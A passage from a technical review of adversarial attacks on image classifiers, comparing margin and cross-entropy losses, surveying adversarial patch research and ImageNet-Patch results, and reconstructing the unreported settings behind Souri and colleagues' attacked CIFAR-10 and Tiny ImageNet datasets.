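On the toy classifier with α = 0.05, the attack fails at ε = 0.10 and succeeds at ε = 0.15, but neither run finds the threshold of 0.143.

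With two classes, the steps are the same as with cross-entropy, because cross-entropy always rises as the margin falls. The two losses can still give different results for three reasons.

With more than two classes, the cross-entropy gradient depends on all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, while the margin loss uses only the wrong class with the highest logit. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong classes, A and B, have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If raising a pixel value increases A's logit at a rate of 1 and reduces B's at a rate of 2, both relative to the correct class's logit, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1. PGD therefore lowers the pixel value when it uses cross-entropy and raises it when it uses the margin loss.

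On very confident networks, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, while the gradient of the margin does not shrink with confidence.

The third difference comes from the floor at −κ. With κ = 0, the gradient of f vanishes as soon as the label changes, so the attack stops changing the image even if the perturbation is still smaller than ε. At ε = 0.2 on the toy classifier, PGD with cross-entropy lowers both features by the full 0.2 and reaches a margin of −0.4. The margin-loss attack with κ = 0 stops after lowering them by 0.15, at a margin of −0.05. With κ = 1, it also lowers both features by the full 0.2.

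### Margin loss and cross-entropy at the same budget

Mądry and colleagues compared the two losses on their adversarially trained networks, with ε = 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack. For the transfer rows, they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network.

| Dataset and setting | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Margin loss, κ = 50 |
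|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white-box | 93.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Digits, transfer | 96.0% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 45.8% | 46.8% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, transfer | 64.2% | 78.7% | not reported |

The attacks on digit images all took 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, the margin-loss attack took 30 steps, while the cross-entropy attack took 20 in the white-box test and 7 in the transfer test.

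In the white-box tests, cross-entropy was stronger by about one percentage point. Raising κ made almost no difference there, as expected, since κ matters only after the label has changed.

The gap is much larger for transfer on CIFAR-10, where the margin-loss examples left accuracy 14.5 points higher even though the attack had over four times as many steps. The floor is a likely cause. If κ was near zero in this test, the attack stopped just past the copy's boundary, which differs slightly from the boundary of the network under test. The digit results support this explanation, since κ = 50 improved transfer a little. A large κ or no floor is therefore better for making images that fool several networks.

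Margin-based losses do better on networks with vanishing gradients. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, runs 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3 on a distilled digit network, and accuracy stays at 1.00. PGD probably fails because of its loss and not because of a lack of adversarial examples, since Carlini and Wagner's original L-infinity attack needed a mean distance of only 0.14 for the easiest target class on their own distilled digit network. A margin-based loss, the DLR, also did better on average across the 43 networks Croce and Hein tested.

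*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compared how many iterations attacks needed to produce adversarial examples with perturbations of equal size. Iterative gradient sign needed the most, despite its reputation for being fast. It also found that cross-entropy optimises faster than the logit loss, but that taking only the sign of its gradient makes the search less precise. The Carlini-Wagner loss was only modestly slower than the alternatives, which suggests that the original attack's long running time comes mostly from its repeated searches over τ and c.

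### One name in the attack libraries

Attack libraries do not use the name consistently. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes a class, CarliniLInfMethod, that follows the original algorithm. The class multiplies τ by 0.9, starts c at 0.00001 and doubles it up to a ceiling of 20, and has no ε setting. By default it allows 10 iterations, compared with 1,000 in *attack_cw.py*. But mlcodepatterns, a catalogue of code changes in machine-learning projects, appears to show a May 2020 version of the same class that did take an ε, along with a learning rate. A reader would therefore need both the class name and the version number to tell which form was used.

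Other libraries keep the two algorithms separate. Hyperion implements the τ penalty, with a rising c and the same lower limit of 1/256. According to Ecosyste.ms, a software index, the library adv_lib labels its Carlini-Wagner attacks "Minimal" and its PGD attack "Budget". SecML-Torch offers the margin as a separate loss function, which its source code defines without a floor.

### Reading a table that lists ε, c and a learning rate

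The same three settings have different roles in the two algorithms:

| Setting | Original attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Adam's step size, usually in the tanh variable | The step size α |
| c | Weight of misclassification against the τ penalty | No effect |
| ε | Not an input; can only filter finished images | Largest change allowed to any pixel value |
| Result | A distance for each image | Success or failure at ε |

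In margin-loss PGD, c would multiply the only term in the loss, so it would not change the sign of the gradient. It would also have little effect if Adam replaced the signed steps, because Adam's steps barely depend on the gradient's scale.

Souri and colleagues give all three settings for their L-infinity attack (ε of 4, 8 or 16, c = 5 and a learning rate of 0.005) and run it for 100 steps. They describe the loss as a difference between logits but do not specify the algorithm. The three values of ε suggest a fixed-budget attack, because the original would produce the same images for all of them. The value of c suggests the original, or a hybrid that minimises a distance term and c · f together while keeping the image inside the ε box. The learning rate fits any of these, since it is the default in *attack_cw.py* and would also work as a PGD step size. Each step would be about 1.3/255, so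 100 steps are more than enough to cross the largest box.

The table also does not show whether the 100 steps are the total or the number per round, or whether c = 5 is a fixed value, a starting value or a ceiling. Souri and colleagues give κ = 0 for the L2 attack but no κ for the L-infinity attack.

These details affect perturbation size. On the toy classifier with ε = 0.2, the original attack changes the features by at most 0.150 and stops close to the boundary. Margin-loss PGD with κ = 1 changes both features by 0.2 and ends well past the boundary, at a margin of −0.4. Someone could label either result "CW L-infinity, ε = 0.2".

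## Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch attack changes only a small region of an image, usually a square, but can set the pixels there to any valid values. The change is easy to see and large in the L-infinity norm, because a single value can change by almost the full range from 0 to 1.

A mask m describes the region, with one entry per pixel value: 1 inside and 0 outside. If p holds the patch's values, the attacked image is

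x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. The patch replaces whatever it covers.

Three attacks are called adversarial patches. A universal patch is meant to work on many images and in many positions, while a per-image patch has to work on only one image, in one position. A bounded patch must also stay within a set L-infinity distance of the pixels it covers, which makes it much weaker than the other two.

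### Universal patches

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) describes a sticker that an attacker could print and place in any scene without knowing the scene in advance. In the paper's demonstration, the convolutional network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it predicted "toaster" with 99% confidence.

They define an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch p and pastes the result onto the image x at location l. Training looks for the patch

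p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target class and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The method is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and another group of co-authors had developed it to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. As *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains, ordinary adversarial noise loses its effect when the camera angle or the lighting changes. Brown and colleagues also averaged over images, which is what makes the patch universal.

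The average covers too many cases to compute exactly, so training estimates it by sampling:

1. Start from an arbitrary patch.
2. Draw a random image, location and transformation, and apply the patch.
3. Compute the gradient of the target's log probability with respect to the patch's values. Rotating, scaling and pasting are all differentiable, so backpropagation works through them.
4. Change the patch to raise the log probability, and keep its values valid.
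5. Repeat from step 2 with new random draws.

This objective can favor a patch with a lower success rate, because the logarithm heavily penalizes probabilities near zero. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.9 in half of all placements and 0.001 in the rest, and another gives it 0.3 everywhere. The average log probabilities are −3.5 and −1.2, so the second patch scores higher. But the first patch succeeds half the time, while the second may never succeed, because another class could have a probability above 0.3 in every placement.

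Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one patch on all five, some on single networks, and some on four networks to test on the fifth. They used a photograph of a real toaster as a control. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations on 400 random test images.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) plots the success rates but doesn't list them. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, read the plots as showing that a white-box patch covering about 10% of the image succeeds about 90% of the time. With 400 images, a 90% rate has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. A photograph of a toaster, the target class, did much worse than the patches, so their success can't be explained only by their resemblance to a toaster.

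Printed patches were less reliable on unknown networks. The patch had some effect on a phone app that the team had not trained against, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

### Per-image patches

Karmon and colleagues studied how small a patch can be when it does not need to survive printing. They attacked Inception v3 with squares of 42×42 pixels on images of 299×299, about 2% of the area. They placed the squares near the corners to avoid covering the main object. The attack raises the target's logit and lowers the logit of whichever class is currently highest, for up to 10,000 iterations or until the target reaches 90% confidence. (The update rule in their printed algorithm has the wrong sign for this.)

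They then made universal patches of the same size by picking a random image and location at each iteration, and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The table gives success rates by three criteria.

| Patch | Target at 90% confidence or more | Target ranked first | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, any values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, any values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
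| Universal, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

"Any values" means that the patch's values could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so an ordinary image file could not store it. Karmon and colleagues give no success rate for per-image patches with valid values. They also describe the per-image trials inconsistently, mentioning both 100 and 110 trials and giving the strictest success rate as 79% in one place and 75 out of 100 in another.

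A per-image patch is fragile. Moving one by a single pixel made the network return to the original label with high confidence. Averaging over locations removes this weakness but lowers the confidence of the misclassification, as the first two rows of the table show. The universal patches are much smaller than those of Brown and colleagues, partly because they only had to fool one known network, without rotation or changes of scale.

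The two teams disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues think a patch is more salient to the network than any real object, so the network ignores the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues tested this by using gradients to change the whole attacked image until the error disappeared, then finding the 42×42 window with the strongest changes. That window overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in under 1% by most of their measures. A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so by most measures the overlap was less frequent than chance would predict. But the test does not rule out the salience explanation, because the easiest place to correct an error may not be the place that caused it.

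### Bounded patches

A bounded patch adds a small perturbation inside the mask:

x′ = x + m ⊙ δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Souri and colleagues used this form and cite Karmon and colleagues' *LaVAN* for the attack, but *LaVAN* sets no such limit. With ε = 16/255, a pixel value of 0.5 can move only between 0.44 and 0.56, whereas an ordinary patch could set it anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose a patch covers only the second feature of the toy classifier, whose margin at (0.6, 0.5) is 1. An unbounded patch can set that feature to 0, which lowers the margin to −1 and changes the label. A bounded patch with ε = 0.15 can lower the feature only to 0.35, which leaves the margin at 0.4 and the label correct. The bounded patch would need ε = 0.25 to reach the boundary. PGD succeeds with ε = 0.15 because it can change both features.

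A bounded patch can never beat the best perturbation that PGD could find with the same ε, because PGD can also make every change the patch can. On a linear classifier, ignoring the limits on pixel values, the patch lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights inside the mask. An 8×8 patch covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, so if the weights were about the same size everywhere, it would need 16 times PGD's ε to have the same effect.

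The results on real networks fit this reasoning. Souri and colleagues' patches left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 76–80%, while PGD left it at about 2%. These figures are weak evidence about the danger of unbounded patches. Masked PGD would be a more accurate name for the attack. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses the same construction to confine FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner perturbations to part of an image, with the aim of making the noise harder to notice.

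Brown and colleagues also describe a patch with an L-infinity limit, but they measure the distance from a picture that the attacker chooses. This disguises the patch as, for example, a harmless-looking sticker. The patch can still look completely different from the pixels it covers, so the limit restricts the attacker much less. For their own disguised patches, they instead penalised the L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. Karmon and colleagues read the plots as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to match the 90% success rate of an undisguised patch covering 10%.

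### Settings

**Size.** A patch's share of the image is more informative than its width in pixels, because a 50×50 patch covers 5.0% of a 224×224 image but 2.8% of a 299×299 one. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) measured the effect of size on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With a patch covering 3% of the image, the robots completed 79.75% of their tasks. The rate fell to 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%.

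An attacker can fix the patch's location, draw it at random or optimise it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) found that optimising the location significantly raised success rates. A randomly placed patch may cause errors just by hiding the object. Testing a patch of random colours at the same locations shows how many errors arise this way.

**Steps and learning rate.** An unbounded patch may need to move a pixel value across the whole range from 0 to 1. A hundred signed steps of 1/255 move it by at most 0.39, which is enough for a bounded patch with ε = 16/255 but too little for many unbounded ones. Souri and colleagues list 100 steps for their patch attack but no learning rate. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 for 3,024 to 5,328 steps, so even the shortest run could move a value across the range about three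 times.

**Transformations.** The transformation ranges used in training should match the conditions in which the patch will appear. Cools and colleagues wanted patches that would work on clothing, so they varied rotation by up to 20 degrees and scale from 25% to 125%, altered shear, brightness, contrast and noise, and simulated creases in the fabric. Patches used only in digital images don't need most of these, and every extra condition makes a patch harder to optimise.

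**Target class.** Some targets are much easier than others. When Karmon and colleagues put universal patches with valid pixel values on images of daisies, the target's average score was 0.96 for "baseball" and 0.13 for "volcano". They suggest that classes with a distinctive local texture are easier to imitate in a small square than classes defined by their overall shape. The original class also matters, since even the baseball patch scored only 0.18 on images of academic gowns. Souri and colleagues do not give a target class or say whether their patch attack was targeted.

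### ImageNet-Patch

A universal patch works on new images, so researchers can store it and paste it onto a dataset later. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built the *ImageNet-Patch* benchmark this way. They made ten patches of 50×50 pixels, each for a different target class, such as "banana", "cup" and "electric guitar". They then pasted each patch separately onto 5,000 ImageNet validation images, which gave 50,000 attacked images.

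They optimised each patch against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, making 5,000 passes through 20 training images with a learning rate of 1. During training, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and moved it up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. They then tested the patches on 127 networks. The table gives the range of results for the 15 networks they examined in detail, three per group.

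| Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Target class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks used to make the patches | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% | 25.6–61.0% |
| Standard training | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 1.7–10.6% |
| Adversarial training | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Data augmentation | 56.6–76.9% | 19.1–63.2% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Much more training data | 73.5–83.8% | 50.7–77.4% | 0.8–10.4% |

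The patches caused many errors on networks they were not made for, but those networks rarely predicted the target class. The target class often rose in the rankings, and on the three standard networks it was among the top ten classes for 14% to 48% of images.

Adversarially trained networks lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 20 to 28 for standard networks, although Pintor and colleagues describe the losses as similar. The adversarially trained networks almost never predicted the target class, so some of their errors may come from the patch covering part of the object. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches on all 127 networks. Accuracy followed clean accuracy closely with random patches but less closely with optimised ones, so hiding part of the image does not explain all of the optimised patches' effect.

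They conclude that data augmentation does not generally protect against patches, and argue that robustness to one type of attack, such as L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, is too narrow a goal. They acknowledge that their benchmark gives only an approximate measure of robustness, because an attacker with access to a network could optimise a patch directly for that network.

Detectors can also easily memorise stored patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from image networks to distinguish clean images from images with one of the ten patches. The best detector classified about 99% of ImageNet images correctly when tested on the patch used in training, but the best average accuracy on the other nine patches was 76.9%.

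### Patches against vision transformers

The networks used to make the ImageNet-Patch patches are all convolutional, meaning they process an image through small local filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token exchange information with all the others. Recent results seem to conflict on whether this makes transformers harder to fool with patches, mainly because some researchers reuse old patches and others make new ones.

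Kumar and Agarwal applied the stored patches to ten networks. Accuracy fell from 76.08% to 29.78% on ResNet-18, one of the networks used to make the patches, and from 82.70% to 60.85% on the larger ResNet-50. It fell only slightly on two transformers, from 85.10% to 82.68% on ViT-B/16 and from 85.74% to 83.71% on Swin-Tiny. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the difference to the transformers' architecture.

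Patches made for the transformer itself are far more effective. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report that white-box universal patches cut ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6% at 40×40 and to 1.2% at 50×50. On DINOv2, a newer transformer, 50×50 patches cut accuracy from 83.8% to 5.0%. The stored patches are also 50×50, so their failure on ViT-B/16 shows poor transfer rather than resistance to patches.

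The exact figures in *STRAP-ViT* warrant some caution because it reports an impossible accuracy of 100.3%, and three rows for a multi-patch attack repeat the results of a different, single-patch attack. Neither error affects the undefended results above, and the gap between 82.68% and 1.2% is too large for small mistakes to explain.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also propose a defence that finds tokens with unusual statistics and scrambles them with random transformations. It restored ViT-B/16's accuracy to about 78%. When they designed patches to evade the defence, accuracy fell by no more than 15%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the defence's own designers, and earlier defences based on randomness failed when outside researchers averaged gradients over the random draws.

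Cools and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of four transformers that they had trained to tell people from other objects. The patches made the networks miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The network with the lowest rate was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. An otherwise similar network pre-trained on the standard version missed 66.40%. This difference is weak evidence that more pre-training data improves resistance, though Cools and colleagues consider it strong. They tested only one network of each type, and the number of optimisation steps differed.

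Their success rates are also hard to compare with those for small patches. The patches started at about 30% of the image area and could grow to 60%. At that size, a randomly placed patch can hide much of a person, and the experiment had no random-patch control. The reported results imply that one network already missed 31% of people in images without a patch, although another table gives its accuracy as 94.2%.

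Transformers are nevertheless a common basis for certified defences, which aim to prove that no patch up to a given size can change the label of a particular image. *MRCert* (2026) uses a transformer, citing the strong results of earlier certified defences built on them. The proof applies to the complete defence, which usually masks or removes parts of the image before classifying it, and does not extend to an unprotected transformer such as ViT-B/16.

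## How the attacked CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet datasets were made

Souri and colleagues built attacked versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with DeepFool, PGD, both Carlini-Wagner attacks and bounded patches. They published most of the attack settings but left out several details that affect the images.

### Four victim models

The attacks used four victim models, all convolutional networks. VGG19 is a plain stack of 19 layers. ResNet50 has shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and ResNeXt50 is a variant that splits each block's computation into parallel groups. In DenseNet121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

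Souri and colleagues trained each network on each dataset for 50 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. They started with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by ten at epochs 25 and 40. They trained on clean images, with no defence against attacks.

The networks correctly classified 94.0% to 95.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images, but only 64.8% to 68.0% of the Tiny ImageNet ones. They misclassified about a third of the Tiny ImageNet images before any attack.

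### The settings, attack by attack

| Attack | Steps | Budget ε | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 50 | none | none listed |
| PGD | 100 | 4, 8 or 16 | α = 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1,000 | none | c = 100 or 1,000; learning rate 0.01; κ = 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100 | 4, 8 or 16 | c = 5; learning rate 0.005 |
| Adversarial patch | 100 | 4, 8 or 16 | 4×4, 8×8 or 16×16 pixels |

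The budgets are in grey levels, the 256 steps of an 8-bit pixel value, while α and the learning rates use the 0–1 scale. Souri and colleagues give the largest budget as 16/255 in one caption, which confirms that dividing a budget by 255 converts it to the 0–1 scale.

For DeepFool, 50 steps is only a ceiling. The overshoot and the number of candidate classes matter more, and the table gives neither.

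PGD's step size of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, which is 64% of the smallest budget, 32% of the middle one and 16% of the largest. The common rule sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. For a 100-step attack, that would be between 0.1 and 0.4 grey levels, so the steps used here are 6 to 25 times larger. The larger steps probably reduce the success rate very little, since PGD usually fools an undefended network within a few steps, but they leave a pattern in the images.

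If PGD starts from the clean image with ε = 4, two upward steps bring the total change in a pixel value to 2.55 and then to 4, where clipping stops it. Downward steps from there bring it to 1.45, −1.10, −3.65 and −4. Except for values close to black or white, the total change is always 0, ±1.10, ±1.45, ±2.55, ±3.65 or ±4. After rounding to whole grey levels, the only possible changes are 0, ±1, ±3 and ±4. A random start would remove most of this pattern, but Souri and colleagues do not say whether they used one.

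The Carlini-Wagner L2 settings, c = 100 and c = 1,000, give much more weight to misclassification than to keeping the distance small. Both values are far above the range that worked best in earlier tests on digits. At the toy classifier's boundary, the distance term has a slope of 0.4, while the misclassification term has a slope of 5c, which is 500 for the smaller value and 5,000 for the larger.

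The toy sum still has its minimum at the boundary for both values of c, but an optimiser may not reach it in 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step changes a mid-grey value by about 0.005. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were mid-grey, that step would have an L2 length of 0.28, longer than the average distance of about 0.15 that Rony and colleagues measured for this attack on their CIFAR-10 network. The distance term then has to pull the image back towards the original. With Adam's default settings, a very large gradient reduces the size of about the next 1,000 steps, which is the whole run, so the image may return only part of the way. A binary search over c would reduce the problem by trying smaller values after each success.

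The caption that gives the 16/255 limit applies it to images from the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack as well as to PGD images. The attack therefore kept its perturbations within that limit, unlike the original algorithm, which minimizes the perturbation's norm instead of capping it.

The patch sizes have different meanings on the two datasets because Tiny ImageNet images have four times as many pixels:

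| Patch | Share of a CIFAR-10 image | Share of a Tiny ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 8×8 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 16×16 | 25% | 6.25% |

Each patch goes in a random location, so a 4×4 patch will often land on the background.

### The mixture of settings

Souri and colleagues describe five adversarial versions of each dataset, one per attack, made with several victim models and settings. They do not say how many images came from each combination, but their results allow an estimate. They report how often their attack-recognition network correctly identified each class of image, and its overall accuracy, which is the average of the class figures weighted by the number of images in each class.

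On CIFAR-10, for example, a network that saw only the attacked images recognised 12.0% of clean images, 73.5% of PGD images, 56.2% of DeepFool images, 73.4% of Carlini-Wagner L2 images, 33.4% of Carlini-Wagner L-infinity images and 58.4% of patched images. With equal numbers in each class, the overall accuracy would be about 51%. The reported figure is 57.5%, so the classes were unequal. These proportions give the right answer:

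| Class | Copies of each test image | Share of the test set | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1.6% | the original |
| DeepFool | 4 | 6.6% | 4 victim models |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 8 | 13.1% | 4 victim models × 2 values of c |
| PGD | 12 | 19.7% | 4 victim models × 3 budgets |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 12 | 19.7% | 4 victim models × 3 budgets |
| Patch | 24 | 39.3% | 4 victim models × 6 settings |

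The same proportions reproduce all twelve overall accuracies in the paper, six for each dataset, to within about 0.1 percentage points. The percentages are rounded, but the close fit makes it likely that every test image was attacked with every victim model and nearly every setting, and that the results were then pooled.

In the patch row, three budgets and three sizes would make nine settings and 36 copies, but 24 copies fit the reported accuracies much better. Perhaps each dataset had only two of the three sizes. If CIFAR-10 had 4×4 and 8×8 patches and Tiny ImageNet had 8×8 and 16×16 patches, the patches would cover 1.6% and 6.25% of the image on both datasets. No CIFAR-10 image would then have a patch covering 25% of its area.

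If the training images had the same mixture, CIFAR-10's 50,000 would have become three million attacked images, and Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 would have become six million. Uncompressed, the six million Tiny ImageNet images would take up about 74 gigabytes at one byte per pixel value, or about 295 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

### Accuracy after each attack

The table gives the percentage of test images that the victim models still classified correctly. The columns for the other three networks give the lowest and highest figures.

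| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, other three | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet50 | Tiny ImageNet, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 94.4–95.7 | 65.1 | 64.8–68.0 |
| DeepFool | 7.4 | 7.9–8.4 | 11.5 | 11.1–11.8 |
| PGD | 2.1 | 2.0–2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.1 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 13.5 | 5.4–13.0 | 2.7 | 1.6–3.2 |
| Patch | 79.0 | 75.8–80.3 | 48.5 | 45.7–51.6 |

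These figures almost certainly come from testing each network on images made against that same network. If the test had pooled the images from all four victim models, three quarters of the images shown to each network would have been made against a different one. Carlini-Wagner L2 images with κ = 0 often fail to fool other networks, so accuracy near zero on all four would be very unlikely.

The L-infinity and patch figures also seem to be averages over budgets. ResNet50's accuracy on PGD images at 4/255 could be as high as 6.3% if the images were split equally among the three budgets and it classified none correctly at 8/255 or 16/255. For the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, accuracy at 4/255 could be between 13.5% and 40.5%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how either attack performs at its smallest budget.

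PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack used the same three budgets, but ResNet50 correctly classified 11.4 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images under the Carlini-Wagner attack. For at least that share of the images, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed an adversarial example that existed within the budget, since PGD found one. Mądry and colleagues found a gap of only one or two points between cross-entropy and the margin loss in white-box tests. The Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore less likely to have been plain PGD with the margin loss, unless some other setting weakened it.

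Patches were more effective on Tiny ImageNet, where they reduced the number of correctly classified images by 24% to 29%, compared with 15% to 21% on CIFAR-10. If the guess about patch sizes is right, the Tiny ImageNet patches covered the same shares of the image but contained four times as many pixels, which gave the attack more values to change. The Tiny ImageNet networks were also less accurate before the attack, so more of their correct predictions may have been close to a decision boundary.

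### Why does DeepFool leave some images correct?

DeepFool has no perturbation budget, so it should succeed on almost every image, but the networks still correctly classified 7% to 12% of the images it attacked.

The limit of 50 steps is unlikely to be the main cause, because DeepFool usually needed only a few steps on the small CIFAR-10 networks in earlier tests. Deeper networks may need more.

Images that the network already misclassifies better explain its accuracy after DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, because DeepFool can push them into the correct class. The table compares the percentage of clean images each network got wrong with the percentage it got right after DeepFool.

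| Network | CIFAR-10, wrong before | CIFAR-10, right after | Tiny ImageNet, wrong before | Tiny ImageNet, right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 34.9 | 11.5 |
| ResNeXt50 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 11.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 35.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG19 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 35.2 | 11.1 |

On Tiny ImageNet, DeepFool could account for the whole figure by pushing only about a third of the misclassified images into the correct class. This is plausible, because the correct class is often a close second when a network makes a mistake. The explanation also depends on the implementation, since some versions of an attack stop immediately if the clean image is already misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack evidently worked from the correct label, because it left almost no Tiny ImageNet images correctly classified.

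Corrected mistakes cannot fully explain the accuracy that remained after DeepFool on CIFAR-10. Even if DeepFool had corrected every misclassified image, the correct classifications of between 1.4% (ResNet50) and 4.1% (VGG19) of the test images would remain unexplained. VGG19 made the fewest mistakes on clean images, so DeepFool had the fewest to correct, yet VGG19 classified the most images correctly after the attack.

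### Rounding to whole pixel values

Rounding may have caused the remainder. Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds changes of 0.4, −0.3 and 1.6 grey levels to 0, 0 and 2, and the classifier may then give the image its original label again.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect in 20 open-source attack tools by comparing each tool's success rate before and after rounding. The rates differed for 14 tools. The gap exceeded 50% for eight of them, and in some cases the success rate dropped from 100% to 10%. FGSM was the only affected tool whose input settings could prevent the problem entirely. If its ε is a whole number of grey levels, every change is too, so rounding has no effect. For ten of the 14 tools, changing the settings did not even reduce the problem.

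DeepFool's perturbations are so small that rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can change them noticeably. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.2, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.2/√3,072 ≈ 0.0036, or about 0.9 of a grey level. On Tiny ImageNet, the same length gives less than half a grey level per value, so rounding would erase an even perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, and their larger changes would remain after rounding.

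Rounding might restore a CIFAR-10 label by moving the image back across the boundary. With the standard overshoot of 2%, a perturbation of length 0.2 puts the image about 0.004 past the boundary. Rounding changes each value by up to half a grey level. These errors behave roughly like random noise and mostly cancel along any single direction, so by a rough calculation they typically move the image about 0.0011 towards or away from the boundary.

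If the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, the image is 0.004 past it, and rounding would restore fewer than one label in a thousand. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations for ResNet-18 were about 82 degrees away from the perpendicular. At that angle, the image is about 0.0006 past the boundary, and rounding would restore around 30% of labels. The true figure is probably much lower, because they also found that most of DeepFool's perturbations were about 10% longer than necessary, which puts the images further past the boundary.

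The unexplained 1.4% to 4.1% falls between these two estimates, so rounding is a reasonable explanation for CIFAR-10. However, Souri and colleagues do not say whether they rounded the images.

If Souri and colleagues stored the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner L2 images in the same way, rounding should have affected both, since the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 also aims for a point just past the boundary. Yet the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack left at most 0.6% of images correctly classified. The large values of c could explain the difference, since they probably left its images further past the boundary than DeepFool's. Rounding could also have contributed to the weaker Carlini-Wagner L-infinity results if that attack stopped as soon as the label changed. PGD keeps raising the loss after it succeeds, so its images should rarely be close enough to the boundary for rounding to restore the correct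 label.

Someone with the victim models could test the hypothesis by running DeepFool and classifying each attacked image before and after rounding. Running it only on images that the network classifies correctly would also rule out the other explanation.

### What a reproduction would still need

Several settings are missing from both the main text and the appendix of Souri and colleagues' paper. Anyone rebuilding the datasets would have to choose:

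- **DeepFool:** the overshoot, the number of candidate classes, and what to do with images that the network already misclassifies.
- **PGD:** whether to start from the clean image or a random point, and whether to use restarts.
- **Carlini-Wagner L2:** whether 100 and 1,000 are fixed values of c or starting points for a binary search, and whether the 1,000 steps cover the whole search or a single value of c.
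- **Carlini-Wagner L-infinity:** the exact algorithm and κ.
- **Patches:** the learning rate, the initial pixel values and the sizes for each dataset.
- **Storage:** the number format and any compression. PNG keeps 8-bit values exactly, while JPEG also discards fine detail, which could remove part of a small perturbation.

The datasets appear to include failed attacks. The networks still classified about 79% of patched CIFAR-10 images correctly, and when Souri and colleagues studied how each attack affected the victim models, they first selected the images whose predicted label had changed from correct to wrong. A reproduction that kept only successful attacks would produce a very different set of patched images.

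The poster for the project's 2024 conference version, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues' *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, lists the same four victim models and five attacks but gives no attack settings. *Hossein Souri CV* links this version to a code repository called REDRL, which is the obvious place to look for them. The repository's settings may differ from those used in 2021, so anyone reproducing the datasets should also compare their accuracy figures with the original ones.

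## When results from different attacks can be compared

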